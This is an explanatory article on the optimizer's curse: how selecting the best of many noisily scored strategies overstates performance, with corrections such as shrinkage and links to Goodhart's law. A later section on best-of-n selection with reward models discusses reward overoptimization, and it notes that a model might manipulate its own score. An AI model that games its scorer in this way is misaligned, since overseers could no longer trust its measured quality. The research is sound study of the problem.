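# Why the best of many simulated strategies disappoints, and how to correct for it

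## Choosing a strategy by simulation

Some strategies are too slow or expensive to test in reality, so people run a set of them through a computer model and adopt the one with the best average result. Investment firms choose trading rules this way, and engineers choose controllers for robots. The chosen strategy tends to do worse in use than it did in the model, even when the model is good and the analysts are careful, because picking the highest of many uncertain scores favours scores that are too high.

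In an invented example, a planner at a water utility needs a rule for how much water to release from a reservoir each week, given the water level and the season. She tests 1,000 candidate rules in a river simulator, running each one through 100 simulated years and generating new weather for each rule. Each year earns points for water delivered and loses points for flood damage. The rules average about 100 points a year, and the highest-scoring rule averages 146. She adopts that rule, and in service it averages about 123.

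Each of her release rules is a *strategy*, or candidate: a rule for acting that can run in a simulator and later in reality. Each simulated year is a *simulated world*, meaning one complete setting of the simulator, with its parameters (how fast the reservoir leaks), its random events (that year's rain) and its structure (the equations that turn rain into river flow). The worlds whose results decide the choice are the *selection worlds*. Write N for the number of candidates, in this case 1,000. Write J(i) for the *real performance* of strategy i, the average result it would have in the setting where the planner will use it. Write Ĵ(i), pronounced "J-hat", for its *selection score*, the average result over the selection worlds. The planner can see Ĵ and wants to know J. Two kinds of error separate them:

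Ĵ(i) = J(i) + e(i) + b(i)

The term e(i) is *random error*. A hundred years of weather are only a sample, and one rule may have been tested on more favorable years than another. The term b(i) is *simulator error*, a lasting difference between the simulator and reality. If the riverbanks in the model hold more water than the real ones, a rule that keeps the reservoir high will look good in every batch of simulated years. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, defines the "true" value of an option as the one an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. Unlimited money might buy a better simulator, but unlimited runs of the existing one would remove only e(i).

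The invented case leaves out simulator error, so b(i) is zero for every rule. The real performances of the 1,000 rules follow a bell curve around 100 points with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10. The random error in each score also has a standard deviation of 10. On average, the top score is then 146, and the rule that earned it has a real performance of 123. The gap of 23 points is the *overstatement*, the chosen strategy's selection score minus its real performance. *Regret* is the real performance of the best available strategy minus that of the chosen one. On average, the best of the 1,000 rules has a real performance of about 132, so the planner's regret averages between 9 and 10 points.

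The planner chose well, since her rule earns 123 and one picked blindly would have earned 100. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) makes the same point about such choices in general, that the naive estimate is too optimistic but the decision itself may be sound. The planner is harmed if somebody relies on the estimate of 146, for example by promising water to a new town.

### How the effect got its name

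In a short 1974 note on capital budgeting, Brown pointed out that a firm's estimates for the projects it adopts will appear over-optimistic in its books, because the firm rejects projects with low estimates. Harrison and March discussed the effect in 1984, using the term *postdecision surprise*. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, define this surprise as the true value of the chosen option minus its estimated value, which is the negative of the overstatement. If every estimate is unbiased and the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest estimate, the expected surprise is zero at best and normally negative.

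The current name comes from Smith and Winkler (2006). *The Optimizer's Curse* credits both earlier works and starts with an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment with a large expected profit. The analysis looks fair, but she remembers that earlier recommendations were somewhat disappointing, and she wonders whether she has grounds for doubt. Smith and Winkler reply that she does, even if her analysts are unbiased, because selection itself produces the disappointment. They argued that their own field understood this poorly, and they proposed adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand.

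A reader, Tim Nieman, noticed that some of the figures printed in Smith and Winkler's paper were wrong. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the wrong figures to an error in their simulation model. In the cases where the options really differ in value, the expected disappointment was substantially larger than they had first reported.

Gelman, Rogard and Lu had meanwhile reached much the same result in a 2007 paper on decision trees. In their problem, a decision-maker does not know which of many situations she will face, and in each she must choose between two options with uncertain payoffs. If she picks the option with the higher estimated payoff in every situation and averages those estimates, she overestimates the value of the whole tree. Many choices between two options can therefore together produce the same bias as a single choice among a thousand. Gelman reports that the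 paper had three citations in almost twenty years, and he thinks Smith and Winkler made the better case for the problem's importance.

It is harder to establish how much of the disappointment in real decisions comes from selection, because few organisations keep their estimates and nobody learns what the rejected options would have been worth. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö used a statistical model to infer the missing values for 5,610 decisions on transport infrastructure from 2000 to 2014, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives. The chosen projects overran their estimated costs by $2.77 billion in total. In the model, only about 24 percent of the overrun came from systematic bias in the estimates, and the rest came from selection. This split is a rather indirect estimate, because it depends on the model being right about projects that nobody built. Still, it goes against the usual explanation of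 cost overruns, which is optimism or deliberate understatement by a project's promoters.

### Similar biases

Overfitting is a closely related problem. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can be made to pass through all ten data points it is fitted to, but it will probably predict an eleventh badly. Because the coefficients were fitted to the noise in those ten points, the model's score on them is too good even before anyone compares it with another model. The planner did no fitting, so if she had picked one of her rules at random, its score would have been right on average. The bias enters only when she compares the scores and keeps the highest. The distinction is less clear in practice, because fitting parameters is itself a search through many candidates. If the planner went on to tune her winning rule on the same simulated years, overfitting and selection would both inflate its score.

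Survivorship bias comes from missing records. If a database of mutual funds drops the funds that closed, the average return of the remaining ones exceeds what investors in a typical fund earned. The planner, by contrast, has all 1,000 scores, and their average is about right. If she threw away all but the winner's score and reported only that one, the optimizer's curse would coincide with survivorship bias, which is why Smith and Winkler liken it to survivorship bias with a single survivor.

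The term *winner's curse* applies to auctions. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described it in 1971 after looking at the poor returns on drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988) explains the reasoning in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies bid for a tract of land that is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average but vary widely, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win, so the winner has probably overestimated the land's value.

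Thaler also describes an experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson, who auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students in Boston. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01 over 48 auctions.

In the auction, many people estimate the value of one object, whereas the planner estimates the value of many strategies herself and has no rival to outbid. Thaler distinguishes a severe form of the curse, in which the winner loses money, from a mild one, in which the prize is worth less than the winner estimated. The planner's overstatement is the same error as the mild form, and many statisticians call both the "winner's curse". The planner is better placed than a bidder in a sealed auction, who cannot see the other estimates before bidding. She has all the scores and can use them to judge how far to trust the top one.

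### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, which covers measures of every kind: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A selection score becomes a target when the strategy with the highest score is adopted.

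Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms called Goodhart's law. They separate a goal (here J) from the imperfect measure used in its place (Ĵ). In their basic model, a decision-maker keeps every option whose measure passes some threshold. Keeping only the top scorer is the same as setting the threshold so high that only one option passes.

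*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. The measure equals the goal plus a random term, so an option with a very high measure probably has both a high real value and a large error in its favour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with ability, so the tallest candidate is seldom the best player.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection favors cases so extreme that the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their range. Damage forecasts based on these readings may fail in a storm even if they work on ordinary days. The planner could have the same problem if her simulator models ordinary water levels well but a full reservoir badly, and the highest-scoring rules keep the reservoir full.

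In *causal* Goodhart, the decision-maker's own action breaks the relation. A builder who puts enough windmills in one place slows the wind that the plans relied on. Likewise, a new release rule might make summer water so dependable that farmers downstream switch to thirstier crops, which would make the simulator's demand figures out of date.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. In the usual example, which may be legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. In the planner's case, the other party might be a consultancy that earns a fee if its rule wins, knows which simulator she uses, and tunes the rule to that simulator's quirks.

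Choosing the best of many simulated strategies always involves the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable, since any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the extreme. The extremal variant also occurs when some candidates operate where the simulator is wrong, which is more likely with a longer list of candidates. Selection alone can produce both variants. The causal variant can arise only after the planner puts the chosen rule to use, because picking a rule from a list doesn't change the river. The adversarial variant can arise only if someone else influences the candidates or the scoring.

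A release rule has no aims of its own, but it is less clear whether a trained AI model does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models that researchers optimized against a learned score, calls a model "adversarial" if it manipulates its own score. According to the paper, its results probably do not cover that case, because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies, and the results might not hold for stronger models.

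*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the regressional variant belongs on the list. It argues that the original law does not seem to be about noise, and that any natural definition wide enough to include noise becomes very wide. The objection has some merit, because the regularity does not collapse under pure noise of the planner's kind. A higher score still indicates a better strategy on average, and choosing the top scorer is still her best move.

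El-Mhamdi and Hoang formalize this difference. They distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure too far makes it useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which doing so causes harm, and prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. The planner's 23 points of overstatement come from noise alone. Her errors follow a bell curve, so very large ones are rare, and more candidates would still give her better rules on average.

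## Why the highest of many noisy scores is too high

Three conditions explain the planner's 23 points of overstatement and make the adopted rule's score too high on average. First, each rule's score is unbiased, meaning that if she repeated the whole test many times with new weather, the rule's scores would average to its real performance. Second, the errors differ between rules, because each rule had its own weather. Third, she adopts the rule with the highest score.

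The winner's score can be too high on average even though each rule's score is right on average. A different rule may win each time she repeats the test, and a rule is more likely to win when its error is positive. The scores of the 417th rule on her list, for example, may be right on average over all the repetitions but too high on average over the few that it wins.

### The proof

The usual proof relies on Jensen's inequality, which concerns convex functions. For a convex function, the average of the function's values is never less than its value at the average. Taking the highest of several numbers is a function of this kind. Suppose two rules score 110 and 90 in one test and 90 and 110 in the next. The highest score is 110 both times, so the highest scores average 110. Each rule's own scores average 100, so the higher of the two averages is only 100. Write E[ ] for the average over many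 repetitions of the test. Then

E[max Ĵ(i)] ≥ max E[Ĵ(i)] = max J(i)

The equals sign holds because we assume each score is unbiased. The right side is the real performance of the best rule, which the adopted rule can equal but never exceed. So the top score is, on average, at least as high as the adopted rule's real performance. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) make this argument in *Valuing Winners* about companies that test several versions of something in a randomized experiment and keep the one with the best result.

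Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that needs no convexity. Let "top" be the rule with the highest score and "best" the rule with the highest real performance. In any single test,

Ĵ(top) − J(top) ≥ Ĵ(top) − J(best) ≥ Ĵ(best) − J(best)

The first step holds because no rule's true performance exceeds that of the best rule, and the second because no rule scores higher than the top-scoring one. The last expression is the error of one fixed rule, which averages zero, so the overstatement on the left averages zero or more. This argument does not assume a normal distribution. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö add that the average is strictly above zero if there is any chance of picking a rule other than the best.

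### What happens when a premise fails

If all the candidates share exactly the same error, the effect disappears. Ben-Haim reproduces a small example from Smith and Winkler's paper, in which two options have equal value and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the decision-maker picks one that is too high. If the two errors are always the same, the top estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors cancel on average. Real cases often lie in between. Rival plans for developing an oil field, for instance, may all rely on one estimate of how much oil is in the ground.

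The planner can make her errors overlap on purpose by running all 1,000 rules through the same 100 years of weather. Unusually favorable weather then raises every score without changing the ranking. If half the variance of her errors (the square of their standard deviation) is common to all the rules, her overstatement falls from 23 points to 13, and the real performance of the adopted rule rises from 123 to about 126.5. Similarity in real performance has the opposite effect. If her 1,000 rules are all small variations on one idea, their real performance hardly differs, and the ranking depends mostly on the errors.

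Scores that are pessimistic rather than unbiased can also cancel the overstatement, but the pessimism has to be severe. The planner would have to deduct 23 points from every score, so that a typical rule worth 100 points scored 77. The right deduction depends on the number of candidates, and with ten rules instead of 1,000 it would be about 11 points. Optimistic scores increase the overstatement. In an illustration by Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, every estimate is too high by half a standard deviation of the random error. That is the whole overstatement when there is one option, but with ten equally good options, selection adds another 1.54 standard deviations, about 75 percent of the total.

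The effect also shrinks when one candidate is far ahead of the others, because noise then rarely changes the winner. Smith and Winkler's corrected table shows how fast it shrinks for three options whose real values are equally spaced, with an error of standard deviation 1 in each estimate.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overstatement | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
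| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

If the best strategy has a true lead of one standard deviation, the overstatement shrinks by only about a third. An analyst can ignore the effect only if the true lead is two or three standard deviations. A large lead in the scores is weaker evidence, because selecting the highest score inflates the lead too.

### How large the overstatement is

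The proofs give the direction of the error but not its size, which requires some assumption about the shape of the distributions. The simplest is that both real performance and random error follow bell curves and are independent of each other. Write m for the average real performance of the candidates, s for the standard deviation of their real performance, and e, without an index, for the standard deviation of the random errors. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores follow a bell curve around m with variance

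σ² = s² + e²

How far above m the top score lies depends on the number of candidates. Let k(N) be the average of the highest of N independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ(v) is the probability that one draw falls below v, the probability that all N do is Φ(v) multiplied by itself N times. A single draw exceeds 3 only about once in 740 tries, but among 1,000 draws at least one exceeds 3 about 74 percent of the time. Averaging over this distribution gives k(10) = 1.54, k(100) = 2.51 and k(1,000) = 3.24. The growth is slow, and much of it comes early: k is already 0.56 for two candidates and 0.85 for three. The top score averages

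m + k(N) × σ

Some of the excess over m is real. A score's distance from m is the sum of a real part with variance s² and an error with variance e². If a score is x points above m, then on average x × s²/σ² of that is real and x × e²/σ² is error. With bell curves this split is the same at every height, so it also applies to the top score. Three results follow:

- The real performance of the chosen candidate averages m + k(N) × s²/σ.
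- The overstatement averages k(N) × e²/σ.
- The best candidate's real performance averages m + k(N) × s, so regret averages k(N) × (s − s²/σ).

For the planner, s and e are both 10 points, so σ is 14.1. Her top score averages 100 + 3.24 × 14.1, or 146. Half of the 46-point excess is real, so the true value behind that score averages 123.

In another invented example, she switches to a more detailed simulator. Each simulated world is a long stretch of weather that produces a single total, and she can do at most 1,000 runs. If we measure everything from the average candidate and in units of s, then m = 0 and s = 1. The error in one run has standard deviation e = 2. If each candidate gets one run, σ is the square root of 5, about 2.24, and only a fifth of any excess is real.

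| Candidates, one run each | Top score | Real performance | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 1.79 |

Testing more candidates helps here, because the winner's real performance rises along with its score. But most of that score is noise. The winner of 1,000 candidates scores 7.25, although even the best candidate's real performance is only about 3.24.

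She could spend the same 1,000 runs on 100 candidates, testing each in ten independent worlds. Averaging each candidate's ten scores divides the error variance by ten, from 4 to 0.4, so σ² falls to 1.4. The top score then averages 2.97, and the chosen candidate's real performance averages 2.12. Compared with one run for each of 1,000 candidates, the top score is down by more than half, but real performance is up by almost half. A manager who compared the two searches by their top scores would adopt the worse strategy.

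### Shrinkage

The same split between real excess and error gives a correction. If a fraction s²/σ² of a score's distance from the average is real, the natural estimate of a candidate's real performance is

m + (s²/σ²) × (Ĵ(i) − m)

Pulling an estimate towards the group average in proportion to how noisy it is is called *shrinkage*. The planner's top score of 146 shrinks to 123. In the detailed simulator with one run per candidate, a score of 7.25 shrinks to 1.45.

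Shrinkage is a special case of the Bayesian remedy that Smith and Winkler recommended. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove that the general version works for distributions of any shape. If a decision-maker replaces each score with the expected real performance given all the scores, then picks the highest of these revised estimates, the expected disappointment is zero. The revised estimates are right on average for any given set of scores, and the choice depends only on those known scores, so picking the highest estimate introduces no further error. An unbiased score, by contrast, is right on average for a fixed real performance, which nobody knows when choosing.

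The formula does not include the number of candidates, N. N determines how high the top score is likely to be, but once the planner has seen that score and knows m, s and e, she learns nothing more from N. Corrections that don't use a distribution for the candidates' real quality have to use N instead, as the deflated Sharpe ratio does for trading rules.

Shrinkage works well only with good estimates of m, s and e. The planner can estimate m from the average of her 1,000 scores. She can estimate e from the variation between a rule's simulated years, because the error in an average of 100 independent years is a tenth of the standard deviation of a single year. To estimate s², she subtracts the error variance of 100 from the variance of the scores, which is about 200, leaving about 100. This is called *empirical Bayes*, because it estimates the prior distribution from the data. If she guessed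 s instead, the result could be far off, since her top score would shrink to 109 with s = 5 but only to 137 with s = 20.

The method doesn't work with only one run per candidate. The scores have a variance of 5, but without repeated runs she can't tell how much of it is error. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö have a similar problem with their data on construction projects. They work around it by using 131 projects that attracted only one bid. Because there was no selection among bids, the gap between bid and final cost shows the estimation error directly.

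According to Berman and colleagues, empirical Bayes works best with many candidates whose real values plausibly come from a common distribution. With few candidates, the estimate of s² is very noisy. For two candidates, their formula squares the difference between the scores, subtracts both error variances and halves the result, replacing a negative answer with zero. If the scores differ by 1 and each error has a standard deviation of 1, the result is negative, so the estimate of s² is zero and both scores shrink to their average. The method can also underrate a candidate that really is far better than the rest, because it treats part of that lead as luck.

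Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's data on California highway contracts give some idea of how much good prior knowledge helps. The state usually hires the lowest bidder, so the error there is a winning bid that is too low. Revised estimates based on the whole dataset would have cut the $2.77 billion overrun to $0.25 billion, but nobody could have computed them at the time because they depend on final costs. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö therefore replaced the group average with the cost estimates that the state's own engineers make for each project from standard prices. Using these rough estimates reduced the overrun to $0.63 billion, although that figure still benefits from some hindsight because the size of the bidding errors came from the same projects.

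### Overstatement and regret

When every score has the same error variance, shrinkage moves all of them towards the average by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. The planner's forecast is no longer too high, but she still adopts the same rule, so her regret doesn't change.

Berman and colleagues relate regret to two versions of the winner's curse. The *selective* winner's curse is another name for the overstatement. The *global* winner's curse is the top score minus the real performance of the best candidate. Regret is the selective curse minus the global curse. In the detailed simulator with 1,000 candidates and one run each, the selective curse is 5.80 and the global curse is 4.01, so regret is 1.79.

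The definitions are easy to confuse, and the wrong figures in Smith and Winkler's original table match the global curse. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the top estimate averages 1.22 standard deviations above the middle option's true value, while the best option's true value is 1.00 above it. The difference is 0.22, the figure they first printed. The corrected figure, 0.54, also includes the value lost when the decision-maker picks one of the other two options.

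A method that reduces overstatement can increase regret. Berman and colleagues give the expected regret for two candidates whose real performances differ by d as d times the probability of picking the worse one. Suppose d is 1 and each score has an error with standard deviation 1. The planner picks the worse candidate 24 percent of the time, so her expected regret is 0.24. If she uses only half her runs to choose and scores the winner on the other half, the new score is unbiased. But she is choosing from noisier scores, so she picks the worse candidate 31 percent of the time and her expected regret rises to 0.31.

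The same trade-off appears in their simulations, which compared the uncorrected score with several corrections on experiments with two options. For regret, they recommend choosing by the uncorrected scores from the full data. For the selective curse, the best method depended on how far apart the options were. If the options were equal or fairly close, *cross-fitting* did best. This means choosing a winner on one half of the data and scoring it on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. If the options were far apart, the uncorrected score was accurate enough. The patterns held with three and four options, and in a simulation with two to ten options based on data from a commercial testing platform. All of these tests had far fewer options than a search through 1,000 candidates, where the overstatement is much larger.

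### When the top scorer is the wrong choice

The optimizer's curse can affect decisions as well as forecasts. The planner's top scorer was still her best choice, and this is always so in the bell-curve model if all the scores are equally noisy, because shrinkage then keeps the candidates in the same order. But the top scorer can be the wrong choice if some scores are noisier than others, even under a bell curve. It can also be wrong if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve.

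Planners often compare a new strategy with the one already in use. Suppose the utility's present release rule has earned an average of 125 points a year over a very long period, so its value is almost certain. The planner's top candidate scores 146, which seems to be a gain of 21 points. But its expected real performance is 123, so switching would lower the utility's average by about two points a year. The candidate is still the best choice among the 1,000 new rules, but the planner should not adopt any of them.

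The order can also reverse between two new candidates. Suppose both come from the planner's usual pool, where real performance averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. She has run rule A for 25 simulated years, so the error in its score has a standard deviation of 20. She has run rule B for 400 simulated years, which reduces that standard deviation to 5.

| | Score | Error (standard deviation) | Fraction of excess that is real | Expected real performance |
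|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 130 | 20 | 0.2 | 106 |
| Rule B | 120 | 5 | 0.8 | 116 |

Rule A has the higher score, but rule B is the better choice because there is about an 84 percent probability that it really performs better. Rule A would need a score of 180 to be an equally good choice. The rule with the higher score can also be the worse choice when both rules have the same number of runs, if one rule's results vary more from year to year. A rule that keeps the reservoir almost full might earn a great deal in dry years and cause expensive floods in wet ones, so 100 simulated years would give a less precise estimate of its performance than of a cautious rule's.

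In a large search, candidates with noisy scores are overrepresented at the top of the ranking. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö construct an example with 20 options in two groups of ten. In the first group, the real values have a standard deviation of 4, and the estimates are 2 points too high on average, with a random error of 1. In the second, the real values have a standard deviation of only 1, and the estimates are 0.1 too high on average, with a random error of 10. The best option is probably in the first group, but the highest estimate is probably in the second. Subtracting the average bias from each group's estimates makes the highest estimate come from the second group even more often, and the average real value of the chosen option falls by about 0.4. Shrinkage would also account for the difference in noise. After the bias is subtracted, it would keep about 94 percent of an estimate's distance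 from the average in the first group and about 1 percent in the second.

All of this requires the planner to know how the real performances of her candidates are distributed, and Ben-Haim questions how she could know that. He suggests a method called *info-gap*, which doesn't use probabilities. The decision-maker states the lowest result she can accept, then picks the option whose estimate could be wrong by the largest multiple of its own error before the result fell below that level. If the planner needs 105 points, rule A could be wrong by 1.25 times its error of 20 and rule B by 3 times its error of 5, so she picks rule B. If she needs 118, the multiples are 0.6 and 0.4, so she picks rule A. Her choice switches at about 117 points. The method doesn't use the pool average, so she can't learn from it that a score of 130 from 25 simulated years is probably mostly luck.

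## When trying more strategies makes the choice worse

In the bell-curve model, a wider search raises both the winner's real performance and its overstatement, because the same fraction of the winner's excess is real at every score. That fraction was one fifth in the planner's detailed simulator with one run per candidate. If the fraction instead shrinks fast enough as scores rise, a wide search can pick a worse strategy than a narrow one.

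### A rare flaw

Suppose that, on average, one candidate rule in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the detailed simulator, perhaps by moving the gates so fast that the model counts some water twice. The flaw adds 20 to the rule's score, but the rule's real performance is −5, so it scores about 15. The best of 1,000 ordinary candidates scores only about 7.25. Because the error in each score has a standard deviation of only 2, a rule that exploits the flaw wins almost every time the pool contains one.

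The probability that none of N candidates exploits the flaw is 0.999 multiplied by itself N times. In that case the winner's real performance averages k(N)/√5, as before. Otherwise it is −5. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

expected real performance = 0.999^N × k(N)/√5 − 5 × (1 − 0.999^N)

For 100 candidates, this is 0.905 × 1.121 − 5 × 0.095, or 0.54.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Average top score | Real performance if there were no flaw | Expected real performance |
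|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 10% | 6.5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 12.5 | 1.45 | −2.6 |

Expected real performance peaks at about 0.74, with around 30 candidates. Beyond about 220 candidates, the planner would do better to pick a rule at random. She can't detect this decline from the top score, because it keeps climbing as she adds candidates.

This is an example of extremal Goodhart. Within the ordinary range, higher scores are better, and a rule that scores 5 has an expected real performance of about 1. But a rule that scores 15 almost certainly exploits the flaw.

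Testing each candidate in more simulated worlds would not expose the flaw, since the flaw raises the score in every world. But if the planner spends her 1,000 runs on 100 candidates with ten worlds each, her pick averages 1.44, because she has fewer chances to find the flaw and the ordinary rules' scores are less noisy.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The same reversal can happen without a distinct flaw if errors have a heavier tail than real performance. A candidate that scores 15 might have a real performance of 3 and an error of 12, or an average real performance of 0 and an error of 15. If real performance and error follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the first combination is about 280 times as likely as the second. But if the probability of an error falls only with the fourth power of its size, an error of 12 is just 2.4 times as likely as an error of 15, while a real performance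 of 3 is still 90 times less likely than one of 0. The second combination is then about 37 times as likely as the first.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result of this kind. They write the score as a real value V plus an error X, and keep only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t. As t rises, the average real value of the remaining candidates returns to the average of the whole pool under these conditions:

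- V and X are independent, and V has a finite average.
- X is *subexponential*, which roughly means that when two errors add up to a very large total, one of them almost certainly supplies nearly all of it.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some power p greater than 1, t^p times the chance that V exceeds t becomes negligible compared with the chance that X exceeds t.

So any improvement from a moderately selective search disappears in an extreme one. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors have light tails, the average real value can instead grow without limit. This happens if V and X are independent, V has a finite average but no upper limit, and the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t as t increases. Bell-curve errors meet the last condition.

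Both results depend on independence as much as on the tails. The planner's flaw did so much damage because the rules that exploited it tended to perform badly in reality. If good and bad rules were equally likely to exploit it, her pick would average 1.02 with 100 candidates, 0.61 with 1,000, 0.67 with 10,000 and 1.12 with 100,000. The average recovers because about 100 rules in a very large pool exploit the flaw, and the search again picks a good one among them.

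Trying more strategies can make the choice worse even when errors have light tails, if the size of the error depends on real performance. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which real values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within 1 of the average have a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. Each score is unbiased, but the average real value of the top scorers falls back to zero because nearly all very high scores go to mediocre candidates.

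### Experiments with language models

The best-known measurements come from *best-of-n* selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The second model, called a *reward model*, learns to score answers from examples of people preferring one answer to another. It corresponds to the planner's simulator, and the answers correspond to her candidates.

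In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality of an answer. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then picked the answers that the smaller models scored highest and scored those answers with the gold model.

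They measured the strength of selection by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far selection shifts the answers away from what the language model would usually write. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score R, measured from the average unselected answer, followed the curve

R = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The gold score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. More training data also helped, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave hardly any improvement over chance.

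The first term corresponds to the bell-curve model. For 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, k(n) is about 1.3 times d, so a gold score proportional to k(n) would be nearly a straight line in d. The second term is the departure from that line, which the team attributed mostly to extremal Goodhart. After its peak, the gold score falls slowly as candidates are added. If the peak were at n = 100, the fitted curve would not return to its starting level until n reached about five million.

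Results for single questions were much less regular. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer selected with n = 10 was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it was a tornado, which had a higher score from the small reward model but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000 it was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

It is unclear why the gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models and found that the scores of 16,000 answers written by a language model looked approximately normal, with no clear evidence of heavy tails. Independent errors with light tails should not make the curve turn down. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that earn an undeserved score also make an answer worse. They also mention that OpenAI's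 reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly confirmed the turning point, while defending best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge a method by how often its answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this standard if the reward model seldom misranks pairs of ordinary answers. Too large an n still hurts performance, and they propose a variant whose performance provably does not decline as n grows.

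The right n depends on how much data the scorer was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. For each reward model, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so that case barely distinguishes the two formulas. If the peak is strictly proportional to the square root, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 40 percent. Their theoretical bounds imply that ten times as much data supports an n about three to ten times as large.

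### Do bounded scores prevent the problem?

The heavy-tail theorem may not apply to real scores, because it concerns infinitely high thresholds and real scores usually have limits. A reservoir cannot deliver more water than flows into it, and an exam score cannot exceed 100 percent. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward can prevent catastrophic Goodhart in their sense.

But a wide search can still find rare errors when their size is bounded. The planner's flaw, for example, never adds more than 20 points. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold, even when both the true reward and the score lie between zero and a fixed maximum. On grade-school mathematics problems, they also found that as n grew, the selected answers became more accurate at first and then less accurate, while the scores of those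 answers kept rising.

A small average error doesn't rule this out. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and a reward model scores every answer correctly except one in 1,000, which is worthless but gets a perfect score. The mean squared error is only 0.001. Yet a search through several thousand answers will almost certainly include some of these, and they will rank at the top.

A cap on the score helps only if enough good candidates reach it. Suppose the planner caps scores at 10 and breaks ties at random. Among 1,000 candidates, ordinary rules almost never reach 10, so a rule that exploits the flaw still wins and her pick still averages −2.6. If she caps scores at 5, about 13 ordinary rules reach the cap, along with an average of one that exploits the flaw. Her pick then averages 0.70, and a larger pool would not make it worse. If the simulator has no flaw, the lower cap reduces her pick's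 average from 1.45 to 1.16, because she can no longer tell good rules from excellent ones.

Capping can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses. Limits on real performance don't favour a wide search either, because once the best ordinary candidates are close to the maximum, adding more can hardly improve the pick but can still include one that exploits a flaw.

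### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to test fewer candidates. In the planner's example the best number is around 30, but she can't work that out without knowing what fraction of candidates exploit the flaw. If only one in 10,000 did, the best number would be more than 200.

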